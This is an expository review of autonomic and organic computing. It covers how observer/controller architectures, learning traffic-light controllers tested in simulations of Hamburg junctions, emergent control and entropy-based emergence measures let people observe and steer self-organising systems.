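# Keeping self-adaptive and self-organising computing systems observable and controllable by people

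## What self-organising computing is, and why its designers worried about control

A self-organising computing system is a set of machines or programs whose parts change their own structure and relations while they run, without a command from outside. A self-adaptive system changes its own parameters or behaviour at runtime to keep meeting goals that people have set. Many systems do both. Researchers have proposed them for data centres, mobile networks, factories and road traffic. Two research programmes in particular have studied them: autonomic computing, which IBM began in 2001, and organic computing, which began in Germany a year later. Both programmes let the machine make some of the decisions that its designers once made in advance. The designers therefore cannot list beforehand what the system will do, so they need another way to see what it is doing and to change it.

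*Organic Computing* (Schmeck, 2008) uses traffic lights to explain the German programme. Detectors in the road measure how many cars arrive, when, how fast and with what gaps between them. A program at the junction uses this data to adjust the light's shortest and longest green times and the extra seconds that each approaching car adds.

### Why decisions moved to runtime

In conventional traffic control, engineers make every signal-timing decision at design time, before the lights go into service. They count cars for a few weeks, then compute and install one plan for the morning and another for the evening. These plans work well while traffic resembles the counts but badly when something like a burst water main disrupts it, and nobody can write a plan for every such event. A junction with four settings, each with ten possible values, has 10,000 configurations, and twenty such junctions together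 have 10^80.

Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess, made this argument in general terms in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). The more components a system connects, the less its architects can foresee how the components will interact, so they leave the interactions to be dealt with at runtime, while the system is operating. IBM's 2001 manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, which set out the idea, focused more on the limits of human administrators. IBM argued that there would be too few skilled administrators to keep the world's computers running, and that even a sufficient number could not make decisions as fast as the systems required. It acknowledged the paradox that engineers would have to build more complex computers to make them simpler for administrators.

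IBM sold computing systems and so had a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the mostly academic researchers at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany shared it. The seminar's organisers, Bellman, Hinchey and colleagues (2008), wrote in *08141 Abstracts Collection* that designers would be unable to anticipate every configuration of an environment full of intelligent devices, so technical systems would have to act more independently.

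The benefits of self-organisation are easy to overstate. Gershenson (2020), in *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, points to real systems, especially in urban mobility, where self-organisation has outperformed classical approaches. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, call it a misconception that organic systems generally perform better than conventional ones. They say these systems return faster to an acceptable range of performance after a disturbance. The two positions are probably compatible, since disturbances are normal in city traffic.

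*Organic Computing* (Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz, 2004) listed several drawbacks of systems that learn. They make mistakes, they produce nothing useful while they are learning, and because they adapt to their inputs, they give outsiders new ways to manipulate them. The paper's example is a learning traffic-light controller that tries turning all four lights at a junction green. A designer writing the timing plan would rule this out almost without thinking, but when a program writes the plan, somebody has to rule it out explicitly. Engineers also used to finish testing before delivery. Tomforde and colleagues argue that they must now rethink validation and verification for changes that happen in service, under real-time and safety constraints.

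### Adaptation, organisation and emergence

Tomforde and colleagues distinguish self-adaptation, which changes a system's parameters, from self-organisation, which changes its structure, meaning its components and the links between them. They prefer to call self-adaptation "self-configuration". For example, a traffic junction adapts itself when it lengthens its own green light by six seconds. Five junctions organise themselves when they link their timings into a green wave along a main road and drop the link when the traffic goes elsewhere.

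Usage in the field is looser than this, and the main disagreement is over how much central direction a self-organising system may contain. Schmeck called a system with *m* largely autonomous elements and *k* control mechanisms strongly self-organised when *k* is at least *m*, and weakly self-organised when a single mechanism directs everything. By this definition, a single junction is weakly self-organised and the street network is strongly self-organised. Anyone who wants to steer a system with one mechanism has one place to intervene, but a network with a mechanism at every junction has as many places as junctions, and a change at one of them may have little effect on the whole network.

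Emergence is a pattern in the behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts. Müller-Schloer and colleagues tied it to large numbers of interacting individuals, the absence of central control, and coherent patterns that nobody programmed. Their simple example is the resonant frequency of an electrical circuit, which belongs to neither the coil nor the capacitor and exists only when the two work together. Two parts are not a large number, but the example shows that an emergent property can be predictable, since a textbook formula gives the frequency exactly. Emergence can also be welcome, as when local timing rules at traffic lights produce a green wave. The same rules might also produce a ring of queues, each blocking the junction that the next one needs. Neither pattern appears in the rules of any single junction, and designers worry about the patterns they have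 not calculated.

### Two programmes and a dispute about people

Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, presented autonomic computing in a speech in March 2001. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. IBM wanted computing systems to configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves in a similar way.

The German initiative grew out of a November 2002 workshop on the future of computer engineering. In 2003 the country's professional societies for informatics and information technology followed it with a position paper, VDE/ITG/GI's *Organic Computing*. The paper defined an organic computer as a self-organising system that adapts dynamically to the needs of its surroundings, and it listed the same four abilities as IBM. A year later Müller-Schloer and colleagues added self-explanation, because a developer who is responsible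 for a self-organising system must still be able to understand and control it. The German Research Foundation funded a priority programme from 2005 to 2011, which Schmeck put at 18 projects and about two million euros a year. The programme was planned in three phases: understand self-organisation, build a toolbox, and apply the tools.

Organic computing researchers distinguished their programme from autonomic computing by the role each gives people. According to Schmeck, autonomic computing removes human users from the control loop, while organic computing emphasises interaction with them. IBM's manifesto partly supports this description of autonomic computing. It described a future in which customers could forget about the systems behind their services and a service provider would automate more than 95 per cent of its administration. In a survey of the field, Huebscher and McCann also give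 less human involvement as the aim.

In Kephart and Chess's design, people still write the policies, which are the goals and constraints that govern everything else the system does. People also handle cases the system cannot resolve. A fault with no known patch goes to a programmer, and an overloaded system alerts its operators and offers them alternatives. Automated functions would at first only collect information, later give advice, and then take over lower-level decisions as people came to trust them.

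The charge is therefore roughly right about daily operation but wrong about goals. Kephart and Chess also saw why writing policy gives people only limited control. An autonomic system reduces the number of human errors but greatly magnifies the consequences of any error in the goals, and engineers will find it very hard to trace bad behaviour back to the policy that caused it. If a traffic department asks only for the lowest average delay, cars on a quiet side street may wait ten minutes, and no junction's settings will show this. Kephart and Chess proposed extra validation of goals, with built-in notions of acceptable behaviour as a last defence. The German researchers also wanted people to be able to intervene in the running system. This difference is real but smaller than Schmeck's comparison suggests, and Schmeck himself described it as an open question whether control by objectives works.

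### The contradiction in "controlled self-organisation"

The German programme wanted what it called controlled self-organisation, meaning self-organisation that people can observe, redirect by changing goals, and override. Schmeck admitted that this sounds like a contradiction, because traditionally a system is either self-organised or controlled. Nine years later Tomforde and colleagues still called the requirement "somewhat contradictory". The difficulty follows from defining a self-organising system as one that changes its structure without outside control, because imposing such control then ends the self-organisation.

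Müller-Schloer and colleagues found the same conflict in engineering practice. In classical top-down design, engineers refine an abstract specification level by level until it determines the product, and they are supposed to anticipate every possible state. Self-organisation works from the bottom up, and engineers adopt it because they want behaviour, within limits, that they did not anticipate. In 2004 these researchers were not yet sure how to reconcile the two.

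Schmeck resolved the logical contradiction by separating having control from using it. In his definition, controlled self-organisation requires that people have many possible ways to intervene but that the system makes most of the decisions in practice. The traffic engineer can overwrite any green time at any junction but on most days changes none of them, and the lights organise themselves whenever nobody intervenes. The definition does not say how the engineer can intervene usefully. Peter Dittrich, a computer scientist at Jena, raised this problem at the Dagstuhl seminar, asking where the controller is in a system with no part identifiable as one, and how people tell it what they want.

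### Observable and controllable

"Observable" and "controllable" have had strict meanings in control theory since Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. In a linear system with *n* state variables, the state *x* changes according to d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* is the input, and sensors deliver the output *y* = *Cx*. The system is observable if the inputs and outputs over some finite time determine its initial state. It is controllable if some input can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, and observable exactly when the matrix that stacks *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*. In a traffic system, for example, a queue in a lane without a detector is unobservable if it never affects a lane that has one.

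In organic computing, "controllable" covers both observing and controlling a system, but the requirements for each are weaker than in classical control theory. Schmeck called a system controllable if people can observe its essential parameters from outside and take control actions that modify its behaviour. They don't have to be able to observe its full state or bring it to every possible state. Stricter requirements would be hard to apply, because the classical tests assume that the engineer knows the matrices *A*, *B* and *C*, and a network that links and unlinks its own junctions changes *A* as it runs. But the looser definition comes with no test, so much depends on who decides which parameters are essential.

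### Goals as regions of a state space

Schmeck's system model makes the looser notion more precise. It consists of a system and a user outside it. The state of the system at any moment is the list of values of all its attributes, for the traffic network its detector readings, signal settings and so on. The user can in principle read almost all of these values and may change some of them. The user also supplies the objectives, in the form of an evaluation function η that assigns *k* numbers to every state. For the traffic lights *k* could be two, with one number for delay and one for stops. The objectives divide the possible states into regions:

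- The target space contains the states in which η is zero, so that nothing is left to improve.
- The acceptance space contains the states that the user regards as good enough, according to a threshold that the user sets.
- The survival space contains the states from which control actions can still bring the system into the acceptance space.
- The remaining states form a dead zone of defects beyond repair.

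In this model, a disturbance is anything that moves the system from one state to another. Schmeck defined the desirable properties relative to a set *D* of disturbances. Suppose a city accepts an average delay of up to 40 seconds per car.

- The network is weakly robust if every disturbance in *D* leaves an acceptable state acceptable. Roadworks raise the delay from 25 seconds to 35, and nobody needs to do anything. Strong robustness requires in addition that target states remain target states.
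- It is adaptable if a disturbance may push it out of the acceptance space but never out of the survival space, and external control can bring it back. The burst water main raises the delay to 90 seconds, and an engineer retimes the lights by hand.
- It is adaptive if it is adaptable and also returns to the acceptance space without external control.
- It is flexible if it copes with a change in the objectives themselves. The council decides that stops, which cause noise and fumes, matter more than delay. Traffic is the same as the minute before, but the acceptance space has moved and the lights have to follow it.

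Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, in *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing*, likewise reserve "flexible" for changes that come from the user.

Under these definitions, whether control counts as external depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Lights that need outside retiming are merely adaptable, but they become adaptive if an engineer adds a control mechanism and counts it as part of the system. Adding an observer/controller does this. The definition of "adaptive" also sets no time limit, so a network that needed a week to recover would qualify, even though the performance advantage Tomforde and colleagues claim for organic systems is a faster recovery after a disturbance.

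A more serious problem is that a proof of robustness covers only the disturbances somebody has listed in the set *D*, and designers moved decisions to runtime because they could not list them all. The acceptance space is also only as good as the criteria used to define it. For example, four green lights at one junction would count as an excellent state if the criteria covered only delay and stops, despite the risk of collisions.

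### The feedback loop, and the main answers

The standard mechanism for bringing a system back to an acceptable state is the MAPE-K loop, which goes back to Kephart and Chess and is named for its steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) and the knowledge they share. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a managed system does the work and a managing system runs the loop on top of it. Monitoring collects details from the managed system and, according to IBM lecture slides (2004), organises them into situations that need analysis. Analysis determines whether anything has to change. For example, at a road junction, monitoring turns detector pulses into queue lengths, analysis compares the resulting delay with the 40 seconds the city accepts, planning selects new green times, and execution writes them to the signal. The shared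 knowledge includes models of the junction and its traffic. The loop can run without anyone present. Mahdavi Hezavehi distinguishes a human in the loop, who helps carry out its steps, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and acts only when necessary.

Researchers have proposed four main ways for people to keep control of such systems. One is to place an observer and a controller over the productive system, an architecture that *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems* (Richter, 2009) presented as one route to controlled self-organisation. Another is to build systems that monitor themselves and can report their state to people. Engineers can also allow a system to reorganise itself only within limits they have verified, so that a traffic system, for example, never uses a plan with four green lights, however well the plan scores. Finally, designers can plan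 for human intervention at runtime by specifying in advance which decisions people will make and when.

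## Supervision by an observer and a controller

The observer/controller architecture adds a supervisor to a system that can already run by itself. The productive part, which organic computing researchers call the system under observation and control, does the work, such as switching traffic lights. An observer measures it and condenses the measurements into a short description of the situation. A controller compares this description with goals that people have set and changes the productive part if they do not match. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) sets out the general design. Its co-authors included Jürgen Branke, Müller-Schloer and Schmeck, and the design spread widely in the German programme.

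### The case for a supervisor

Richter and colleagues proposed reconciling top-down design with self-organisation by leaving the parts their freedom and reacting to the results, including completely unexpected ones. This is much less work for the designer than planning for every situation. When writing the supervisor's goals, a traffic engineer can specify that an average delay of 90 seconds is unacceptable without foreseeing how a ring of blocked junctions might form.

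With this arrangement, the system can also keep working if the observer and controller fail. Kantert and colleagues compare two ways of heating a room. In a classic control loop, the controller switches the heater directly, so the heating stops when the controller breaks. In the organic version, a simpler unit reads the temperature sensors and runs the heater, while the observer and controller above it only adjust that unit's behaviour. If they break, the unit still heats the room but controls the heating less well.

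People use the supervisor to enter goals and read the state of the system. Richter insists that users must be able to correct the system from outside, and that developers must always be able to guarantee ultimate human control, because the system may behave in unanticipated ways. Engineers can also add the supervisor to equipment they already trust. Prothmann (2011), in *Organic Traffic Control*, fitted it to ordinary traffic-light controllers, which keep working without it.

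The system fails gently when its supervisor fails only if the productive part works tolerably on its own. Richter expects this part to run in a "suboptimal way" without supervision, which is acceptable for a heater, but another system might gridlock.

### One cycle, from measurement to action

At Prothmann's junctions, for example, the monitor samples the road detectors at a set rate, and a log file stores the readings from every round. The pre-processor turns the readings into more useful quantities, here the hourly traffic flow for each signal group (a set of lights that switch together). It extrapolates this flow from the cars served during the last ten signal cycles. Averaging over only two cycles would reveal a change in traffic sooner, but many random bunches of cars would also look like changes.

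The data analyser then describes the condition of the whole. In a robot swarm it might look for clusters or compute an entropy measure of order. At a junction it estimates the average delay per car,

*t* = Σ *M*ᵢ*t*ᵢ / Σ *M*ᵢ,

where *M*ᵢ is the flow through signal group *i* and *t*ᵢ the average delay there. The predictor estimates how the situation will develop, so that the controller can act before a queue has formed. Extending the latest trend in a straight line works for a few minutes ahead and gets less accurate after that. The aggregator smooths the results and passes them to the controller as a list of "situation parameters".

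The controller holds a table of rules. Each rule links a condition to an action and has a fitness value that records how well the action has worked. An action selector picks the best rule for the current situation and applies its action. The controller then waits for a fixed time before an evaluation unit compares the new situation with the goals and updates the rule's fitness. Without this delay, the controller might attribute an earlier action's effects to the latest one, or correct the same problem twice and overshoot. If no rule matches the situation, an adaptation module supplies a new one.

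The controller also determines what the observer measures, through settings that Richter calls the model of observation. These specify which attributes to sample, how often to sample them, and which methods of analysis and prediction to use. A central observer rarely has the sensors, bandwidth or energy to follow a large system in detail, so it has to focus on what currently matters. After an accident, for example, the controller could request detailed data from the blocked road and coarse data from everywhere else. This saves resources, but an operator who relies on the observer then sees only what the controller has selected, and may take longer to notice a second problem in a district with coarse data.

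Prothmann implemented neither the predictor nor an adjustable model of observation. Leaving out the predictor kept the observer simple, and leaving out the adjustable model did no harm because the experiments had spare computing power. The traffic results below therefore come from a reduced version of the architecture.

### Where the user's goals enter

People state their goals in an objective function, which the controller uses to score rules and to search for new ones. In Prothmann's general form, the function is a weighted sum of measures such as delay, stops and queue length for each signal group, and a traffic engineer chooses the measures and their weights. If a turning lane has room for only five cars, the engineer can give its queue length a heavy weight. The experiments used only average delay.

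The controller picks signal plans automatically, so delay and stops have to be summed into a single number. If they were kept separate, often no plan would be best on both, and the controller would have no basis for choosing. The engineer must therefore decide in advance how many seconds of delay one avoided stop is worth.

Changing the weights redirects the system without anyone rewriting its rules, which is the flexibility organic computing is meant to provide. However, Richter points out that a controller with only a fixed table of rules could not respond to new goals. Even a learning controller needs time to adapt, because its rules were scored under the old weights.

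### Two levels of learning

Prothmann built the first learning level from XCS, a learning classifier system designed by Stewart Wilson. Such a system keeps a population of if-then rules and scores them by experience. A traffic rule's "if" part gives a range of flow for every signal group, and its "then" part gives a signal plan. A rule might cover 400 to 520 cars an hour from the north and 200 to 320 from the west, and give the north 35 seconds of green and the west 20. The system stores each rule's predicted delay, the typical error of that prediction, and a fitness based on accuracy, so a rule that correctly predicts a long delay can be fitter than one that wrongly predicts a short delay.

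To choose a plan, the system collects all the rules whose ranges include the current flows. It averages the predictions for each plan these rules recommend, giving fitter rules more weight, and applies the plan with the shortest predicted delay. The plan stays active for at least two signal cycles. The system then uses the measured delay to correct every rule that recommended the plan.

According to Richter, a great advantage of classifier systems is that people can potentially read their rules. An engineer can check a single traffic rule, unlike a single weight in a neural network. But in Prothmann's experiments, every rule for the larger of the two junctions needs ten flow ranges, and the rule base grew to between 200 and 400 rules, many of them overlapping. Reading them one at a time gives only a limited idea of what the junction will do next.

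Ordinary XCS creates rules at random and tries them in its environment. A junction has thousands of possible plans, and most random ones would drastically increase the delay. In Prothmann's modified version, XCS-T, a second level creates new plans using a simulated junction. When the observer reports traffic that no rule covers, an evolutionary algorithm starts with eight candidate plans. In each generation, it produces 24 new plans by mixing pairs of parents and adding small random changes, then keeps the best eight from both parents and offspring. The algorithm tests plans with either AIMSUN, a traffic simulator that models individual vehicles, or a standard formula for delay at fixed-time lights.

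The algorithm describes each plan in such a way that every candidate is valid. It gives phase *i* (the part of the cycle in which a particular set of movements has green) a weight *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes the phase's duration as

*d*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ + (*x*ᵢ / Σ *x*ⱼ) · (*T* − *L* − Σ *m*ⱼ),

where *m*ᵢ is the phase's minimum duration, *T* the length of the cycle and *L* the time needed for changes between phases. Take a 90-second cycle with 15 seconds of changes and three phases of at least 10 seconds each. This leaves 45 seconds to distribute. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 turn them into 10, 15 and 20 extra seconds, so the phases last 20, 25 and 30 seconds. No choice of weights can push a phase below its minimum.

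The winning plan becomes a new rule for flows within 60 vehicles per hour per lane of those tested. Narrowing this range to 40 lowered the average delay in a simulated morning from 23.0 to 22.7 seconds but required about 60 per cent more optimisation runs.

A search with the simulator can take several minutes, but the lights need a plan at once, so the first level copies the rule whose original traffic was most similar to the current traffic and widens the copy to fit. Before using the copy, it checks that the plan's green times can handle the number of cars. If no rule passes this check, the junction uses a default plan.

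Because Prothmann's controller stores its rules, it can also reuse the plan it found for last Monday's rush hour when similar traffic returns. Anytime learning, an earlier method from robotics, likewise tests strategies in a simulator while a robot is running, but it replaces the old strategy with the new one, so the robot has to learn again when earlier conditions return.

### Why the separation matters for safety

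The second level lets the system make most of its mistakes in a simulator as it learns, so they don't delay real drivers. More generally, Richter notes that testing a bad strategy in the real system can be extremely costly or make the system fail permanently. A simulator is also faster, so the search can reject hundreds of plans in the time a real junction would need to try a few.

The simulator mainly protects against plans that perform badly. Prothmann relies on fixed limits to prevent collisions. A traffic engineer specifies the minimum green times, the permitted phase changes and the clearing times between conflicting movements, and the learning system can choose only among plans that respect them. The ordinary traffic-light controller also keeps its built-in safety checks, so the learning system cannot turn all four lights green, even if its objective function would reward this.

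The protection against poor performance is incomplete, though. A widened rule applies a plan that no simulation has tested for the current traffic. Every simulator also simplifies, so its best plan may not be the best one at the real junction. When this happens, the first level corrects the rule's score, but only after drivers have waited in the queue. According to Richter, someone has to update the model once it differs too much from reality.

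Faulty goals are harder to catch, because both levels use the same objective function. If it leaves something out, a plan that is bad in that respect will still score well, both in the simulator and on the street. In Prothmann's experiments, minimum green times and a maximum cycle of 120 seconds prevent the worst neglect of quiet side streets, but only because engineers anticipated the problem. Kantert and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that an organic system will behave well. They claim instead that such systems work well in changing environments, which has to be tested by experiment.

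### Three ways to intervene

Richter distinguishes three ways in which a controller can influence a self-organising system. It can change the local rules by which the parts act, as when it gives a junction a new signal plan. It can change the number of parts or which parts communicate with each other, as when it links five junctions into a green wave. Parts that act on information from their neighbours will behave differently if they get different neighbours. Finally, the controller can change the environment and let the parts respond, as in Richter's simulation of a chicken cage, where it uses noise to break up dangerous crowds.

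A controller can change local rules only if the parts accept new ones, which animals such as chickens do not. Changing the environment works even on parts that nobody can reprogram, if they can sense the change, but it affects every part within range, including those that were behaving well. In each case, Richter wants the controller to guide the system with as little effort as possible and to avoid stopping and resetting it.

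### The Hamburg junctions

Prothmann tested the architecture on computer models of two junctions in Hamburg. K7 has three arms and seven signal groups for motor traffic, and K3 has four arms and ten such groups. The vehicle counts came from a traffic census and covered a normal working day from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. Prothmann compared the results with those of the signal plans the city used, one for the morning and one for the afternoon. The observer/controller could change the length of the cycle and of each phase but not the order of the phases. Each experiment covered three consecutive days, starting with an empty rule base, and Prothmann ran it ten times with different random arrivals.

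| Junction | Test of candidate plans | Reduction in average delay, day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | Delay formula | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| K7 | Traffic simulator | 15.4% | 16.1% | 16.6% |
| K3 | Delay formula | 20.9% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| K3 | Traffic simulator | 20.8% | 21.1% | 23.2% |

Most of the improvement came on the first day, so the controller learned quickly. Its memory also reduced the number of searches for new plans, which at K3, with the traffic simulator, fell from 145 on the first day to 33 on the third. The simple formula did nearly as well as the simulator, but it applies only to lights with fixed phase lengths.

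K3 also exposed a weakness in the observer. When traffic rose steeply at the start of the morning peak, the average over ten cycles lagged behind the true flow. The controller therefore chose plans meant for lighter traffic and briefly did slightly worse than the city's plan.

Several things suggest that the gains would be smaller on a real street. The city's plans changed only once during the simulated day, so they were an undemanding comparison for a system that adapts every few minutes. The real K3 can also extend some green phases when cars are waiting, whereas the simulated version always gave them their maximum length. Prothmann expected this to have little effect because it involved at most four signal groups. The models were also not calibrated to local driving. In the runs with the traffic simulator, AIMSUN was both the "real" junction and the second level's test bed. Prothmann used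 different random arrivals in the two and gave the controller only data that real detectors could supply, but the second level's model still matched the simulated junction more closely than it would match a real street.

These experiments measured delay. The claim that organic control reduces stops appears in *Organic traffic lights* (2009), a press report that mentions "tests at busy junctions in Hamburg" and a significant reduction but gives no figure. Prothmann states that the thesis experiments, including those at the Hamburg junctions, were simulations, though readers of the press report could easily assume the tests took place on the street. Prothmann treats deployment as a separate matter, which would require additional detectors and a small computer at the junction, both of which were available. Later work by Tomforde, Ohl and Thomsen, *Incident-Aware Distributed Signal Systems in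 Self-Organised Traffic Control Systems*, extended the approach to green waves that respond to incidents, and again tested it in simulation. The results make a good case for a field trial, which is still needed to confirm them.

### Control without a supervisor

Peter Dittrich's question about where to find the controller in a self-organising system leads to the objection, which applies to the whole design, that if a supervisor measures and corrects the system, much of the order comes from the supervisor. A single central supervisor also brings back the bottleneck and the single point of failure that self-organisation was supposed to remove. In practice, the supervisor may intervene often. In one of Prothmann's tests at K3, with the recommended settings, it changed the signal plan every six minutes on average.

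*Emergent Control* (Dittrich and Kreyssig, 2011) describes an alternative in which the user states a goal for the whole system and a translator turns it into rules for the individual parts. The parts follow these rules, and the desired behaviour emerges from their interactions. No component measures the state of the whole or feeds it back, although users may watch the result and change their goals.

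A simple example is a container that should hold *x*ᵣ molecules. A feedback controller counts the molecules present, *x*, and adds or removes some at a rate proportional to the difference between *x*ᵣ and *x*, so that d*x*/d*t* = *k*(*x*ᵣ − *x*). Under emergent control, molecules appear at a constant rate *kx*ᵣ and each one disappears with probability *k* per unit of time. This gives the same equation, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*ᵣ − *kx*, so the number of molecules settles at *x*ᵣ without being counted.

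In the second example, the user wants a certain number of clusters in a population of numbers. The program repeatedly picks three numbers at random, copies the one farthest from their average with a small random change, and overwrites a random member of the population with the copy. Clusters form by themselves, and larger populations form more of them. Dittrich and Kreyssig could not derive the relationship mathematically, so they ran simulations with different population sizes and used the resulting curve to find the size that usually produces the number of clusters the user wants.

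Dittrich and Kreyssig also compared emergent control with feedback control in a small simulation of the container, a grid of 10,000 cells. Emergent control reached the target almost at once and stayed there. Feedback control took at least 20 steps to come close and kept oscillating, but it needed far fewer operations. They conclude that feedback control tends to need less computation, but tends to become unstable when a system is large, decentralised or heavily disturbed.

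However, the set-up favoured emergent control. Its rules worked in every cell, while the feedback controller could add or remove molecules only at one edge, so its changes took time to spread. With the chosen value of *k*, emergent control deleted every molecule and restocked the grid at each step, which explains both its accuracy and its overhead.

Which method is more robust depends on what goes wrong. If the mechanism that adds molecules works at half strength, the container settles at *x*ᵣ/2 under emergent control, and no component registers the error. Under feedback control it still reaches *x*ᵣ, only more slowly. If the sensor fails and always reads zero, the feedback controller keeps adding molecules indefinitely, while emergent control is unaffected because it uses no sensor.

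Emergent control lets people steer the system but does not measure whether it has responded as intended, which is a serious drawback for those who want to stay in control. It can be combined with an observer and a controller, since changing local rules is already one of Richter's three kinds of intervention. The observer could count the clusters, and the controller could adjust the population size when the count is wrong.

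### One supervisor or many

Defenders of the observer/controller architecture can answer much of the objection by pointing out that it doesn't require a central supervisor. Designers can give every part its own observer and controller, or arrange them in levels, with local supervisors at the bottom and others above them that handle groups. In Prothmann's traffic network, for example, each junction supervises itself, and neighbouring junctions choose partners, agree on a common cycle length and time their green phases to form a green wave, without a control centre.

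Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer (2008), in *Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures*, compared central and distributed versions of the observer/controller architecture in a simulated crossing without traffic lights. Two streams of cars met at right angles, and each car tried to get across as soon as possible. Without supervision, the cars, which were the productive part of the system, blocked one another in the middle, and some never got out.

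Both the central and the distributed versions gave priority to cars that had waited longer. The central controller added up the waiting times in each stream and held back the stream with the lower total. In the distributed version, each car had its own observer and controller, which compared the car's waiting time with those of its immediate neighbours.

In the simplest case, where all cars drove straight on, the central version let 3,821 cars through in 10,000 time steps and the distributed one 3,570. But Cakar and colleagues found that the distributed version did better in less regular traffic, when some cars turned, when some broke down for a while, and when unsupervised cars came from the opposite directions. It also responded in about half the time, 14 milliseconds against 29, but the cars had to exchange three and a half times as much data.

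This is evidence that local supervision can cope with disturbances, though it doesn't show that central supervision must fail. The central controller gave priority to whole streams and ignored conflicts between individual cars, so the experiment changed both the level of detail and the location of control at once. Cakar and colleagues chose the coarser method because a central controller with limited computing power cannot direct every car once there are too many. They suggest a design with both levels, in which the central controller gives orders in simple situations and leaves decisions to the cars in complicated ones, but they had not yet worked out when to switch.

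Distributing the supervisor makes human control harder. An operator who wants fewer stops across a city has to express this as goals for several hundred junctions, which is the translation problem that Dittrich and Kreyssig describe. Richter considered ultimate human control essential and studied only the central version in detail. A hierarchy is a compromise in which the supervisors at the top work with more abstract goals and leave details to those below, much as a company's management does. The operator can then set a goal for the whole city in one place, but the upper levels must still translate it for the junctions, and an error in this translation reaches all of them.

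## Detecting collective behaviour that nobody designed

A supervisor, whether central or local, can correct only what it can detect. Some problems are easy to detect because designers know what to measure, such as the average delay at a junction. An emergent pattern is harder to detect because it lies in the relations between many parts, each of which may be working normally. Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006), in *Quantitative Emergence*, pointed out that people watching a self-organising system can judge intuitively whether a pattern has emerged, but a technical system needs an automatic test. They proposed a test that uses entropy, a measure of disorder from Shannon's information theory, and built it into the observer in an observer/controller architecture.

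Richter lists the requirements for such a test. It must give a reading while the system runs, because the controller acts on that reading. The reading should stay within a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, and should not depend on how many parts the system has. A higher reading must mean more order, although 0.4 need not mean twice as much order as 0.2.

### Order as a fall in entropy

The observer first chooses an attribute that all the parts have, such as their position, and divides it into a finite number of values. It then counts how many parts have each value, turns the counts into proportions, and computes the entropy

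*H* = Σ *p*ⱼ log₂(1/*p*ⱼ),

where *p*ⱼ is the proportion of parts with value *j*. Entropy is zero when all the parts share one value and reaches its maximum, *H*ₘₐₓ, when every value is equally common. Emergence is the difference

*E* = *H*ₘₐₓ − *H*,

measured in bits. Dividing *E* by *H*ₘₐₓ gives the relative emergence *e*, which lies between 0 and 1.

If 40 animals are spread evenly across a pen with four zones, each zone holds ¼ of them and the entropy is log₂4 = 2 bits. This is the maximum, so emergence is zero. If 34 animals (85 per cent) gather in one zone and two (5 per cent) remain in each of the others, the crowded zone contributes 0.85 × log₂(1/0.85), or about 0.20 bits, and the other three together contribute 3 × 0.05 × log₂20, or about 0.65 bits. The entropy falls to about 0.85 bits, so emergence is about 1.15 bits and relative emergence about 0.58.

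The observer repeats this for each attribute of interest and passes the controller the list of results, which Richter calls the system's fingerprint. A few numbers then summarise the positions and movements of the whole herd.

The formula measures order but not its origin. Mnif and Müller-Schloer define emergence as order that arises through self-organisation, but the formula would also give 1.15 bits if a farmer drew the animals to one corner by rattling a feed bucket. To exclude such cases, an observer needs separate information about outside interventions.

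A high reading also doesn't show whether the order is harmful. A green wave is welcome, but Richter's simulated lifts developed order that nobody wanted. Each lift stopped at the nearest call in its current direction. This rule is good for a single lift, but several lifts following it tended to bunch together and travel up and down as one, so passengers waited longer. Whoever sets up the observer has to decide which kinds of order should trigger a correction.

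### Real ordering and changes of description

Entropy also falls when the observer describes the system in less detail. If the 40 animals are spread evenly and the observer switches from recording each animal's zone to recording only its half of the pen, the entropy drops from 2 bits to 1 although no animal has moved. This could easily happen because the controller in Richter's architecture can request coarser data to save bandwidth.

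The error matters most when emergence is calculated as the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end, a version that Richter also gives. This calculation works only if the analyst keeps the description fixed or subtracts the part of the fall in entropy that the new description causes. In this example, the new description causes the whole fall. Comparing the entropy with its maximum avoids this false alarm, because the maximum also drops from 2 bits to 1. But readings at different levels of detail are still not quite comparable. In the crowded pen, merging the zones in pairs changes the relative emergence from 0.58 to 0.53.

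Gershenson and Heylighen (2003), in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, show that the choice of description can even decide whether order seems to rise or fall. Applied to the pen, their numbers give the following movement:

| | North-west | South-west | North-east | South-east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| After | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Three observers of the same herd measure different changes in its entropy, depending on what they record. The one who records all four zones sees entropy rise from 1.72 to 1.97 bits, so the herd has become less ordered. The one who records only west and east sees it fall slightly, from 1 bit to 0.97, because an even split has become 16 against 24. The one who records only north and south sees it rise from 0.72 bits to 1.

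The choice of attribute has the same effect. When scattered, motionless agents gather into a swarm, their positions become more ordered, but their velocities, which were all zero, become more varied. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of describing systems and that any dynamical system can be described as self-organising. This matters less to someone who has to control a particular system, because their purpose helps them choose which attribute to watch. The farmer cares about crowding because it kills animals, so position is a better attribute to watch than, say, colour. Gershenson and Heylighen suggest choosing the description that makes the system's next state easiest to predict. This is a sensible rule for modelling, but it might leave out the attribute that shows the harm.

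### Why the chickens crowd

Richter tested the entropy measure on a simulation of chickens in a crowded cage, from a collaboration between computer scientists and veterinary researchers in Hannover. Chickens in such cages often chase a wounded bird and peck it to death, and farmers can lose up to half their animals this way.

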